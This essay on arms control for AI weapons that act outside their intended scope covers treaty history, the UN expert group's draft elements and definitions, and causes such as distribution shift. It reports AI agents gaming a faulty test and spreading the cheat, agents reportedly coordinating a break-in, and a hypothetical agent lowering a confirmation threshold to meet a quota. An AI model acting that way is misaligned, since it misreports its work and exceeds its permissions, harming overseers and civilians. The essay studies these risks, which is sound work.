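# Arms control for AI weapons that act outside their intended scope

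## What arms control does, and what it means for a weapon to exceed its scope

Arms control is the practice of states agreeing to limit which weapons they hold, how many they hold, where they put them, or how they use them. Most of its history concerns weapons whose behaviour follows from their construction, such as missiles and gas shells. Since 2013 diplomats have also discussed autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Engineers increasingly train the software that controls these systems on data instead of writing out each rule. A trained system can act in ways that neither its designers nor its commanders expected, so an agreement about it has to cover behaviour that nobody could list when diplomats wrote the text.

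### What a working regime needs

An arms control regime, meaning a treaty and the inspections and institutions that maintain it, needs four things. Its members have to agree on a defined item or act to control. They need a way to observe whether the others comply. Someone has to be held responsible for a breach. And each member needs a reason to stay in.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 plainly defined the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had to give up as all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead prohibited an act, the use of poison gas in war, and left states free to own the gas. *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (Klare, 2018) traces the protocol to public horror at the gas attacks of the First World War. To check compliance with the 1987 treaty, each side's inspectors visited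 the other's missile bases and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 assigns responsibility most clearly. Governments answer to the other members, and each must pass criminal laws under which people can be tried for making or using chemical weapons. The convention also gives states a reason to remain, because members may not sell certain industrially useful chemicals to countries outside it.

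A regime that loses one of these tends to lose the others. Inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty stopped in 2001. Years later, the United States accused Russia of fielding a cruise missile with a prohibited range. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The two governments never agreed on how to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. An inspector can in principle measure a missile's range, but it is much less clear what an inspector would measure to determine how trained software will behave in new surroundings.

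### The laws of war and the UN talks

International humanitarian law, the law on how states and armed groups may fight, applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, even when no arms control treaty is in force. Under two of its main duties, as Klare explains, fighters must distinguish enemy combatants from civilians (distinction), and the civilian casualties of an attack must not be out of proportion to the military need for it (proportionality). Fighters must also take precautions, such as checking a target before firing. This law mostly lets commanders hold a weapon but regulates how they use it, whereas an arms control treaty usually removes or limits the weapon beforehand.

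The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty from the early 1980s whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, on humanitarian grounds. It has 128 member states (Italian Foreign Ministry, 2026), which decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every member. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of elements, the possible contents of an agreement. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, listed the main parts in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*: a characterization of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement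 and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. The elements are not legally binding. The group's mandate was to write them "without prejudging its nature", and Türkiye stated in another United Nations transcript that their references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards. In November 2026 the members chose only to "elaborate" an instrument, and its legal status remains unsettled, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The elements developed through successive drafts known as the rolling text. The draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) is good evidence of what states were close to accepting, but it is not the final wording. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

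### A weapon that waits for its target

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Klare gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which searches a designated area for enemy radars and, when it finds one, strikes it on its own. People choose the area and the kind of target before launch, but nobody then picks the individual radar or the moment of attack.

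The Harpy fits what Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, call the common definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It also fits the definition in the December draft, which still counts a system as autonomous when a human operator has set the target parameters. States disagree about several words in these definitions, especially "identify" and "lethal", but few of those disagreements affect a weapon like the Harpy.

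*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, which are easily confused. (UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, an independent research body in Geneva.) It defines autonomy as the freedom a system has in how it pursues its goals, which is a matter of degree, and intelligence as the system's ability to work out the best course of action. The Harpy has a lot of autonomy but little intelligence. It can attack alone, but it does so by looking for radars, and an operator can describe everything it might do in a sentence or two. More capable software increases the number of things a munition might do with the same autonomy.

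### Three ways to leave the intended scope

An AI weapon's intended scope is the set of targets, places, conditions and actions for which engineers designed and tested it and officials approved it. For each launch, the commander also sets mission parameters, which are limits such as target type, area, duration and number of attacks. Out-of-scope behaviour is anything the weapon does outside its intended scope, whether or not it breaks a rule.

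Warnings about such behaviour often group together events that can be quite different. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), for instance, describes in a single passage systems that adapt in unanticipated ways, develop strategies outside their original programming and act beyond their intended functions. To separate these, suppose an army fields a successor to the Harpy, with a camera and software that its makers trained in simulation. The commander allows it to strike one air-defence radar within four hours, inside a square of coast twenty kilometres on a side.

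The munition may meet conditions nobody approved it for. Suppose engineers tested it on recordings from open country, but the area the commander assigns it includes a fishing port. Harbour and ship radars send out pulses that were not in the tests. The software mistakes one of them for an air-defence radar, and the munition dives on the harbour master's mast. Only the surroundings have changed since testing, not the software or its parameters. Engineers call this difference between the data used in training and testing and the data met in use "distribution shift". Spazian and colleagues list it among the most common data problems in autonomous systems. An enemy can cause it deliberately by altering a radar's signal. The army can also cause it by sending the munition somewhere its approval did not cover, in which case most of the fault lies with people.

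A munition can also stay within its permissions and use them in a way nobody foresaw. Suppose it is back in the open country where its makers tested it, and in the second hour it finds a real air-defence radar on a truck inside the box. Training rewarded the software for making sure targets were destroyed, and it learned that a vehicle next to fuel burns more reliably. It follows the truck for fifty minutes and strikes when the driver pulls into a filling station. The target, area, time and number of attacks are all within what the commander allowed. The commander meant the four hours as time to search, but the software used them to choose when to strike, which nobody had thought to restrict. Mission parameters are always less detailed than the intentions behind them, so they nearly always leave some room for this.

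The munition may also change or break its own limits. Suppose the makers let the software add radar signatures to its target list during flight, so that an enemy cannot escape by switching to a new signal. Over the coast, it adds a signature that only the coastguard uses and attacks a coastguard radar. Or it reaches the edge of the box without finding a target and crosses the boundary, because its software ranks finding a target above staying inside. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Spazian and colleagues observe that intelligent systems become more autonomous because people choose to give them more autonomy, not spontaneously. That is true of the target list, which a programmer left open to change, but the programmer may not have foreseen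 what the software would add.

A single flight can combine these events. If jamming corrupts the satellite navigation, the munition is operating in a condition it was not approved for, and it may then leave the box because its position estimate is wrong. Which event came first still matters, because the remedies differ. Testing in more varied places would help with the fishing port. Locking the mission parameters would stop the target list from growing but would not help at the filling station, where the munition stayed within every parameter. A shorter time window would help there, though even ten minutes leaves the munition some choice of when to strike.

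Whether the conduct is lawful is a separate question. The strike at the filling station may violate humanitarian law if a commander should have expected excessive civilian deaths. If a munition strays outside its assigned area and destroys an enemy radar in empty desert, it has exceeded its intended scope, but probably without any violation of that law.

### Predictability and understandability

How well people can foresee such conduct depends on how predictable the system is. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study, uses "predictability" in two senses. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions and their consequences in a particular deployment. The study treats understandability separately, as how well a given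 person can grasp how and why the system does what it does.

Suppose the munition's software picks the right radar in 95 of 100 trials and is as accurate in the field. Its technical predictability is then high, and an army that launches forty of them can expect about two errors. But the army cannot predict which two will err, where the other thirty-eight will strike, or who will be nearby, and a longer flight over a busier area makes these predictions harder. Raising the rate to 100 in 100 would remove the errors but leave most of the other uncertainty, because operators send out a weapon that searches when they do not know what is there.

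The invented strikes differ in the same way. Technical predictability failed at the fishing port because the software recognised radars worse than it had in testing. At the filling station, the software did what its training had rewarded, perhaps very consistently, but the commander could not anticipate a particular action. Good test scores would not have revealed that problem unless the testers had happened to include a filling station in the simulation.

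Understandability affects both, although how strongly is debatable. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people can never be completely confident in how an opaque system will behave, so opacity always brings some unpredictability. That seems too strong as a general rule. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they predicted its effects well enough from experience. But experience is a good guide only when conditions are similar. Conditions over the fishing port are different, and a crew that doesn't know how the software recognises a radar has little basis for predicting what it will do. After a strike, investigators who cannot reconstruct what the software did will also have trouble telling whether the cause was a misread signal or an altered target list, since both may leave the same crater.

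Spazian and colleagues report that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, because they depend on the people involved and the surroundings as well as on the machine. The makers of the munition may be able to predict its behaviour very well over desert, while a newly trained crew can hardly predict the same munition over a port. This matters for treaty drafting, because nobody has a figure for predictability like the 500 kilometres in the 1987 treaty, which applied to every missile of a type, wherever it stood and whoever operated it.

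## How AI systems come to act in ways their designers did not foresee

A weapon can leave its intended scope for at least five reasons. It may meet conditions unlike those in its training. It may have learned a goal that only resembles the one its makers had in mind. Someone may have changed its software after officials approved the weapon. Other systems working alongside it may alter what it does. And a general-purpose AI agent with access to tools may complete its task by means that nobody approved. The evidence is strongest for unfamiliar conditions, because researchers have tested military image recognition directly. Evidence for the other causes comes largely from software agents that write code, and only some of it applies to weapons.

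### Unfamiliar conditions

Engineers build a target recogniser by training software on a large collection of labelled pictures. A training program adjusts the software's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. This process can reinforce any feature that predicts the label. If most tanks in the collection stand on sand and most trucks on asphalt, the software can come to rely partly on the colour of the ground when it should rely on the turret. In use, the software applies the same weights to each new picture and produces a label, often without any warning that the picture resembles nothing in the collection.

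*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of sensor inputs, p(x), changes, as when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. In a label shift, the proportions of the correct labels, p(y), change, although each kind of object looks the same as before. In a concept shift, the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), changes while the inputs stay the same. For example, if an army hands its pickup trucks over to a relief agency, the correct label for the same picture of a truck changes from military to civilian. A better camera would help with the night pictures but not with the trucks, because their appearance hasn't changed.

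Soldiers who camouflage a vehicle deliberately create a covariate shift, because the vehicle no longer looks like the uncamouflaged ones a detector was trained on. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle and tested it on seven of those types. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 for both identifying and locating objects, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the photographs were close-ups, so the vehicles were easy to find and the difficulty was telling the types apart. Confusing one type with another can still matter a great deal, since the seven types included the German Leopard 2 tank and the Russian T-90.

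An opponent who designs a pattern to defeat the software may do more damage. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that such patterns cut a widely used detector's average precision from 99.5 to 38.2 per cent, in tests with backgrounds that varied in weather and season. But the researchers assembled the test images in Photoshop, and a painted vehicle under real light might be easier to recognise.

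Armies have trouble collecting enough data to close the gap between training and the battlefield. Military pictures are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect, as Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, and a small training set makes a mismatch with the battlefield more likely. Civilian pictures are a weak substitute. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of freely available detector on 3,316 video frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. None of these frames could have been in a public model's training data. The detectors only had to apply the labels "person" and "vehicle", and the best approached an average precision of 30 per cent. This shows how little skill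 with civilian pictures carries over to military ones, though the figure does not describe an actual weapon, since no sensible army would field a detector this inaccurate.

The detector that performs best in familiar surroundings may not perform best elsewhere. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 detector configurations on pictures of imitation landmines. YOLOv12-Small scored highest on scenes from Italy, where the training pictures were taken, with 0.908 out of 1. RF-DETR-Large scored highest on scenes from the United States, with 0.799. The team also found that the original dataset had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American pictures. Correcting the labels raised one detector family's average score on those pictures by about 25 percentage points, so some apparent failures in unfamiliar conditions are due to errors in the test data.

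### Failures that are certain to come but that nobody can name

In *Known Unknowns*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems will inevitably suffer failures that are impossible to anticipate. A system can match its test performance only if the data it collects in use are complete, accurate, relevant and of the kind it was tested on. War damages sensors and fills the air with smoke, and opponents have a motive to deceive the system, so it will eventually receive data that don't meet these conditions. Engineers can test for any condition they think of, so the failures that remain are mostly ones that nobody thought of.

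In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Kelsey Atherton gives the example of an infrared sensor that detects the heat of several radiators standing close together, which the software then classifies as people. Soldiers would know to look out for this error if a trial had revealed it, but otherwise they would probably discover it after the shooting was over.

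Even a small error rate also makes at least one error very likely when software makes enough observations. Suppose it misjudges one observation in a million and makes three million observations in a campaign. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 95 per cent.

Self-driving cars have a better public record than weapons because American regulators require companies to report crashes. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026) sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 by cause. In half of them, another vehicle rear-ended a self-driving car that had braked, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other road users. Missed detections and planning mistakes accounted for the remaining 17 per cent. Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only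 these last categories, but she adds that researchers had long known about false detections, so the industry was presumably surprised only by how many crashes they caused.

In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for kinds of failure. Stein and colleagues studied camouflage because it was an obvious source of trouble, and a rough error rate for camouflaged tanks is now available. The word fits individual failures much better, since an army that launches forty munitions may expect two errors without knowing which munitions will make them.

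### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews operating the American Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two aircraft from their own coalition, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer classified objects by criteria that programmers had written, so the cases show that a mismatch between expected and actual conditions can cause harm even in a system that does not use machine learning.

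On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria for one. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly by answering the battery's coded challenge, had failed. A simpler unencrypted code might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The board of inquiry thought that if the battery's crew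 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the aircraft was misclassified as an attacking ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), so agreement among several crews did not protect the pilot.

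The American and British inquiries explained the Tornado's loss differently. US Central Command blamed the failed transponder and found that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed its procedures and rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board counted the transponder as one of several contributory factors, along with the broad criteria, the firing doctrine and the isolation of the battery, whose communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. In a written statement in Hansard (2004), a British minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, because planners had good reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would not answer. The Defense Science Board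 (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that the coded identification system had already performed badly in many training exercises.

The committee observed that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but that in the 30 days of the Iraq campaign Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If, purely for illustration, the software detected every missile and mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, an attack by 200 missiles with 200 friendly aircraft in the sky would produce 200 true alarms and most likely no false ones. In Iraq, the same software would produce 9 true alarms and about 41 false ones. This is a label shift, because only the mix of flying objects has changed. The real Patriot's error rate was far lower, but a larger proportion of friendly aircraft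 would still increase the share of alarms that are false.

The committee recommended more oversight and control by operators. It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews had engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. A report that covered only the system's intended task would have been almost entirely positive.

### A goal that stands in for the intended one

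Engineers can also train software to choose actions. They cannot write a commander's intentions as a formula, so they score the software on something they can measure, such as targets destroyed in a simulator. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. It produces a policy, a rule that links each situation to an action, which is fitted to the score even where the score differs from the commander's intentions. The munition at the filling station had a policy trained on a score that did not account for bystanders.

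Software can learn the wrong behavior even when it is scored correctly in training. If every missile launcher in a simulator has a generator beside it, a policy that targets generators gets a perfect score. The designers may not notice the error until the munition flies over a town and targets a hospital's generator.

Reward hacking is when a system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and use tools. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent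 broke this rule. In another experiment, Vaid gave all the agents the same prohibition but also told some of them that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the 68 agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 that were not.

One well-known story about an AI weapon is not based on any experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes forbade a strike, and the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After engineers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Newspapers reported this as a test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the Air Force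 had never run such a simulation, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running the simulation.

The story correctly describes a badly chosen score, because a drone that gains points only for destroying sites misses out on points whenever someone calls off a strike. But software can learn to remove its operator only if the simulator includes an operator it can remove and the software happens to try this during training, or if it can work out such a plan from general knowledge of the world. A munition trained to steer towards radars meets neither condition. The story is not evidence that any weapon has acted this way.

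### Changes after approval

Officials approve one version of a weapon's software, but armies have strong reasons to update it. The Australian Army Research Centre argues that training data rarely represents real military conditions, which makes a model's performance "fragile and transient", and that AI systems must therefore support regular updates. Without them, munitions will keep searching for outdated camouflage. But retraining a model on new data changes its weights and may introduce faults that the approved version did not have.

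An update can cause faults in tasks it was not meant to change, because the same weights serve every task. When Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs, scores rose on pictures from the air and fell on pictures from the ground. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to a share of their training pictures, and their detector's score on camouflaged vehicles recovered from 56.8 to 69.9 without any clear loss on uncamouflaged ones. The score on multi-spectral camouflage, which the generator drew poorly, fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although with three training runs that difference may be due to chance. When they adapted the generator to this kind of camouflage and used more of its pictures, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the overall score was 64.9. A team that tests only the condition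 it meant to fix would miss such losses.

Makers can retest a weapon after they update it, but not when it learns during a mission, because it may attack within minutes of the change. The munition that added a coastguard radar to its own target list was an example. Learning in the field also lets an enemy influence the training, for instance by switching on decoy signals near things it wants the weapon to attack.

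An AI system's behaviour can change while its software stays the same. A language model's output depends on the text already in its working session, which serves as a kind of memory. Vaid used released models with fixed weights throughout. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat while working on one problem, 70 per cent cheated on the next, where no cheat was in view, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent, so restarting the agent removed most of the effect. Comparing the model's weights before and after would have shown no difference, which is a problem for proposals to ban weapons from modifying themselves.

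### Systems that work together

When several systems cooperate, one system's output becomes another's input. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions that create feedback loops, particularly in swarms, and consider them more likely where systems rely on machine learning. For example, two munitions might share their reports. One detects a tractor and reports a missile launcher with 60 per cent confidence. The other has a poor view, combines that report with its own faint evidence and reports 70 per cent. The first munition's software treats this as independent confirmation and raises its own figure to 80 per cent. Both figures have risen without any new observations, and each munition may have passed every test on its own.

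Vaid's study tested how other agents affect an AI agent's behaviour. It ran 17 preregistered experiments, with the design and predictions recorded before the data were collected, on 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. In small teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent where the record held only honest work.

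Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

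Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true: agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, and the visible code gives them a method they might not have found alone. The second fits the results with rejected cheats better.

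The spread of cheating was far from universal. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents kept to the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Drones that exchange only positions and target reports cannot pick up a neighbour's method. The results are still a warning about testing units singly, because a model that seldom broke the rule alone broke it almost every time alongside certain other agents. Systems on opposing sides also interact, which could escalate a conflict, and their makers cannot test them together beforehand.

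### General-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent can act in more ways than a target recogniser, which only produces labels, sometimes wrong ones. The agent receives a task in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, and runs programs, searches files or sends messages until the task is done. The people who assign the task approve the aim but seldom list the permitted means, because that would take longer than doing the work themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examines an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

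The same tendency could look undramatic in a headquarters. A targeting officer asks an agent to have thirty confirmed targets ready by six in the morning. By four it has found twenty-two. The settings file that defines "confirmed" as 90 per cent confidence happens to be editable, so the agent lowers the figure to 80 and eight more targets qualify. The officer receives thirty confirmed targets on time, and the munitions that later strike the eight extra sites work as designed.

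Cummings wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of AI inside weapons still followed hand-written rules, but that significant efforts were under way to add neural networks, including agents built on generative models. Outsiders can hardly check this estimate because armed forces publish little about how their systems perform. General-purpose models have a clearer route into the work that surrounds the weapons. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop AI agents for military work. The awards do not establish that a language model selects targets, but a model that only sorts intelligence for a targeting staff can affect what they attack, even if a person approves every strike.

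Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, in part because it reasons badly about space. She cites tests in which GPT-4 scored 53 per cent at best. That model dates from 2023, and its successors are far more capable, so this part of her case has weakened. But greater capability does not make an agent more predictable, because an agent that can finish a task in more ways gives its commander more possible actions to foresee.

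Experiments with software agents show that systems trained with current methods sometimes break a rule in their instructions when following it would keep them from getting a passing score. These experiments cannot provide an error rate for weapons. Vaid's agents could read their own tests, rewrite their code and take up to twenty steps before submitting, while the image recogniser in a loitering munition can do none of this. For such munitions, the camouflage experiments and the Patriot inquiries are a better guide. The agent experiments become more relevant as armies give their software access to tools, memory and a choice of means, which at present is more likely to happen in headquarters systems than in munitions.

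## Deciding which systems a treaty covers

Most arms control treaties identify weapons by features that an inspector can see or measure, such as a missile's range or a launcher's construction. This works because objects that look alike usually do the same things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on this similarity. Once one launcher had held or fired a type of missile, the treaty counted all launchers of the same design as launchers for that missile, so nobody had to examine each one.

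Software breaks this link between how a weapon looks and what it does. Two drones from the same production line can differ in that one needs a pilot to steer it to its target while the other finds a target alone. A rule that covered every drone of a type would include thousands of piloted drones because of a few autonomous ones and, for the most common types, hobbyists' drones as well.

### A drone that becomes autonomous overnight

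Suppose an army buys ten thousand small drones, each with a camera, a processor, a radio and a kilogram of explosive. With the first version of the software, a pilot watches the camera picture and steers until impact. With the second, the pilot marks a truck on the screen when the drone is a few hundred metres away from it, and the software keeps the drone pointed at the truck even if jamming cuts the radio link. The third version adds a detector trained on pictures of military vehicles. If the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, the drone searches the ground and attacks the first vehicle the detector labels a military truck. Technicians install each version from a laptop, and the drones' number, size, weight, range and warhead stay the same.

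Drone makers in Ukraine have already added software that completes the approach to a target the pilot has picked. They did so because both armies jam radio links, and a link is most likely to fail in the last stretch, when the drone flies low and hills or buildings block the signal. Some weapons may go further. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Russia's Lancet loitering munition among the AI weapons already in service. The Lancet has flown widely in Ukraine, and its software can reportedly find targets by itself. Outsiders depend on such reports because a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program is steering.

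The step from the second version to the third matters most for a treaty, but it is easy to miss because the army receives only a file. Under the December draft of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), states should review modifications to "existing LAWS" that significantly affect how they identify, select and engage targets. The drone was not an autonomous weapon before the third version arrived, so the update would not be a modification to an existing one. Its owners would have to notice that by installing it they were adopting a new weapon.

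### Purpose, capability or use

A treaty could define autonomous weapons by what their makers designed them to do, what they can do, or what they do in an attack. The table shows how each definition would classify the hypothetical drone.

| Case | Design purpose | Capability | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third version, but pilots always steer by hand | Inside, if autonomous search was part of the purpose | Inside | Outside |
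| Second version, whose tracker jumps from the marked truck to another vehicle | Outside | Inside only if a fault counts as a capability | Inside, but only after the strike |
| First version, with the third ready on a server | Outside | Inside only if software that nobody has installed counts | Outside |

A purpose test gives makers certainty, since they know what they set out to build. It also excludes equipment that could select a target only by accident. But out-of-scope behaviour departs from the purpose by definition, so the test is weakest when a weapon does something its owners did not expect. An army could also avoid the test by describing the third version as a piloted drone with a backup for lost links.

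States argued over this in the expert group's last session. Speech-recognition software produced the UN's unofficial transcripts of the session. In the transcript for 31 August, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate opposes "design 2" (evidently "designed to") as a loophole that would narrow the scope. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Israel and Greece preferred wording in which components operate together "to identify, select and engage" a target. Israel thought this tied the components more clearly to those functions. Germany, Norway and several other states wanted the word "can".

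Capability is an older test. A 2012 Pentagon directive covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes the directive as the origin of the most common definition. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, likewise defined an autonomous weapon as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information it gathers and constraints programmed in advance. She concluded that such weapons already existed.

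Owners cannot escape a capability test by promising to steer the weapon by hand, but somebody has to know what the weapon can do. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its fuel and mass, but they discover many of the abilities of trained software only during testing or afterward. An army could honestly declare that its second-version drones never choose a target and be wrong. Uninstalled software is even harder to deal with. Counting it would make almost any drone with a good processor an autonomous weapon, while excluding it would let a state keep the third version on a server and install it when a war starts.

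A test based on use does not require guessing about a system's abilities, and it is the only one of the three that clearly covers the tracker that jumped. Like the Geneva Protocol, it limits an act rather than an object, so it cannot stop a factory from building a weapon. It also applies to an unexpected act only after it has happened. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) combines use with design in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes a ban on systems "designed or used" so that the presence of a person triggers them. A state could not avoid that ban by building a drone to attack vehicles and then sending it after soldiers.

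### What paragraph 25 covers

The expert group used capability to decide which systems to cover. Paragraph 25 of the set of elements, which diplomats call a working characterization, covers any combination of one or more weapons with technological parts "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening.

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the paragraph. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that whether the characterization covers a system depends on what the system is capable of doing, not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and its only comment on this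 paragraph was that the characterization was descriptive and left room for future understandings.

On this reading, the third version of the drone counts from the moment technicians install it, whatever the army calls it and however its pilots fly it. The first version, with better software stored on a server, probably does not count, because software that is not on the drone is hardly "operating together" with it. In den Bosch did not address faults. A tracker that jumps to another truck has literally shown that it can engage a target nobody chose, but lawyers could reasonably reply that a system is capable only of what it does reliably, or at least by design.

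The reference to loss of life came out of a separate dispute. Some delegations insisted on the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that others objected because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic. Belgium feared that referring to lethal force would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. A compromise sub-paragraph keeps a system that can kill inside the characterization even when an army uses it only against objects. The Harpy is therefore included even though it attacks radars, because radars often have crews.

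### Targets that people have chosen

By the last session, paragraph 25 also included an exception that was not in the December draft. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

In den Bosch explained that such a group is one these people have chosen themselves, for example a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, such as enemy tanks, and the system decides which objects belong to it and which to attack, the characterization still covers the system. Three days earlier, Norway had said it understood the exception to apply to one vehicle with a known licence plate, or to "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not to three identified enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, because they are not together in space and time. In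 den Bosch's explanation does not clearly require the targets to be together, so under that explanation the exception might apply to the soldiers.

The exception excludes the second version of the drone, and with it much of the last-stretch guidance in Ukraine, provided that the pilot really picks the target. It also makes coverage depend on use again, although the definition is based on capability. A third-version drone seems to fall outside the characterization in an attack where the pilot marks a truck, but inside it an hour later when the link fails before the pilot can mark a target. If the tracker jumps from the marked truck to a bus, the exception appears to apply because the pilot had determined a specific target, even though nobody chose the bus. Humanitarian law still governs the strike, but any extra safeguards in the set of elements might not apply.

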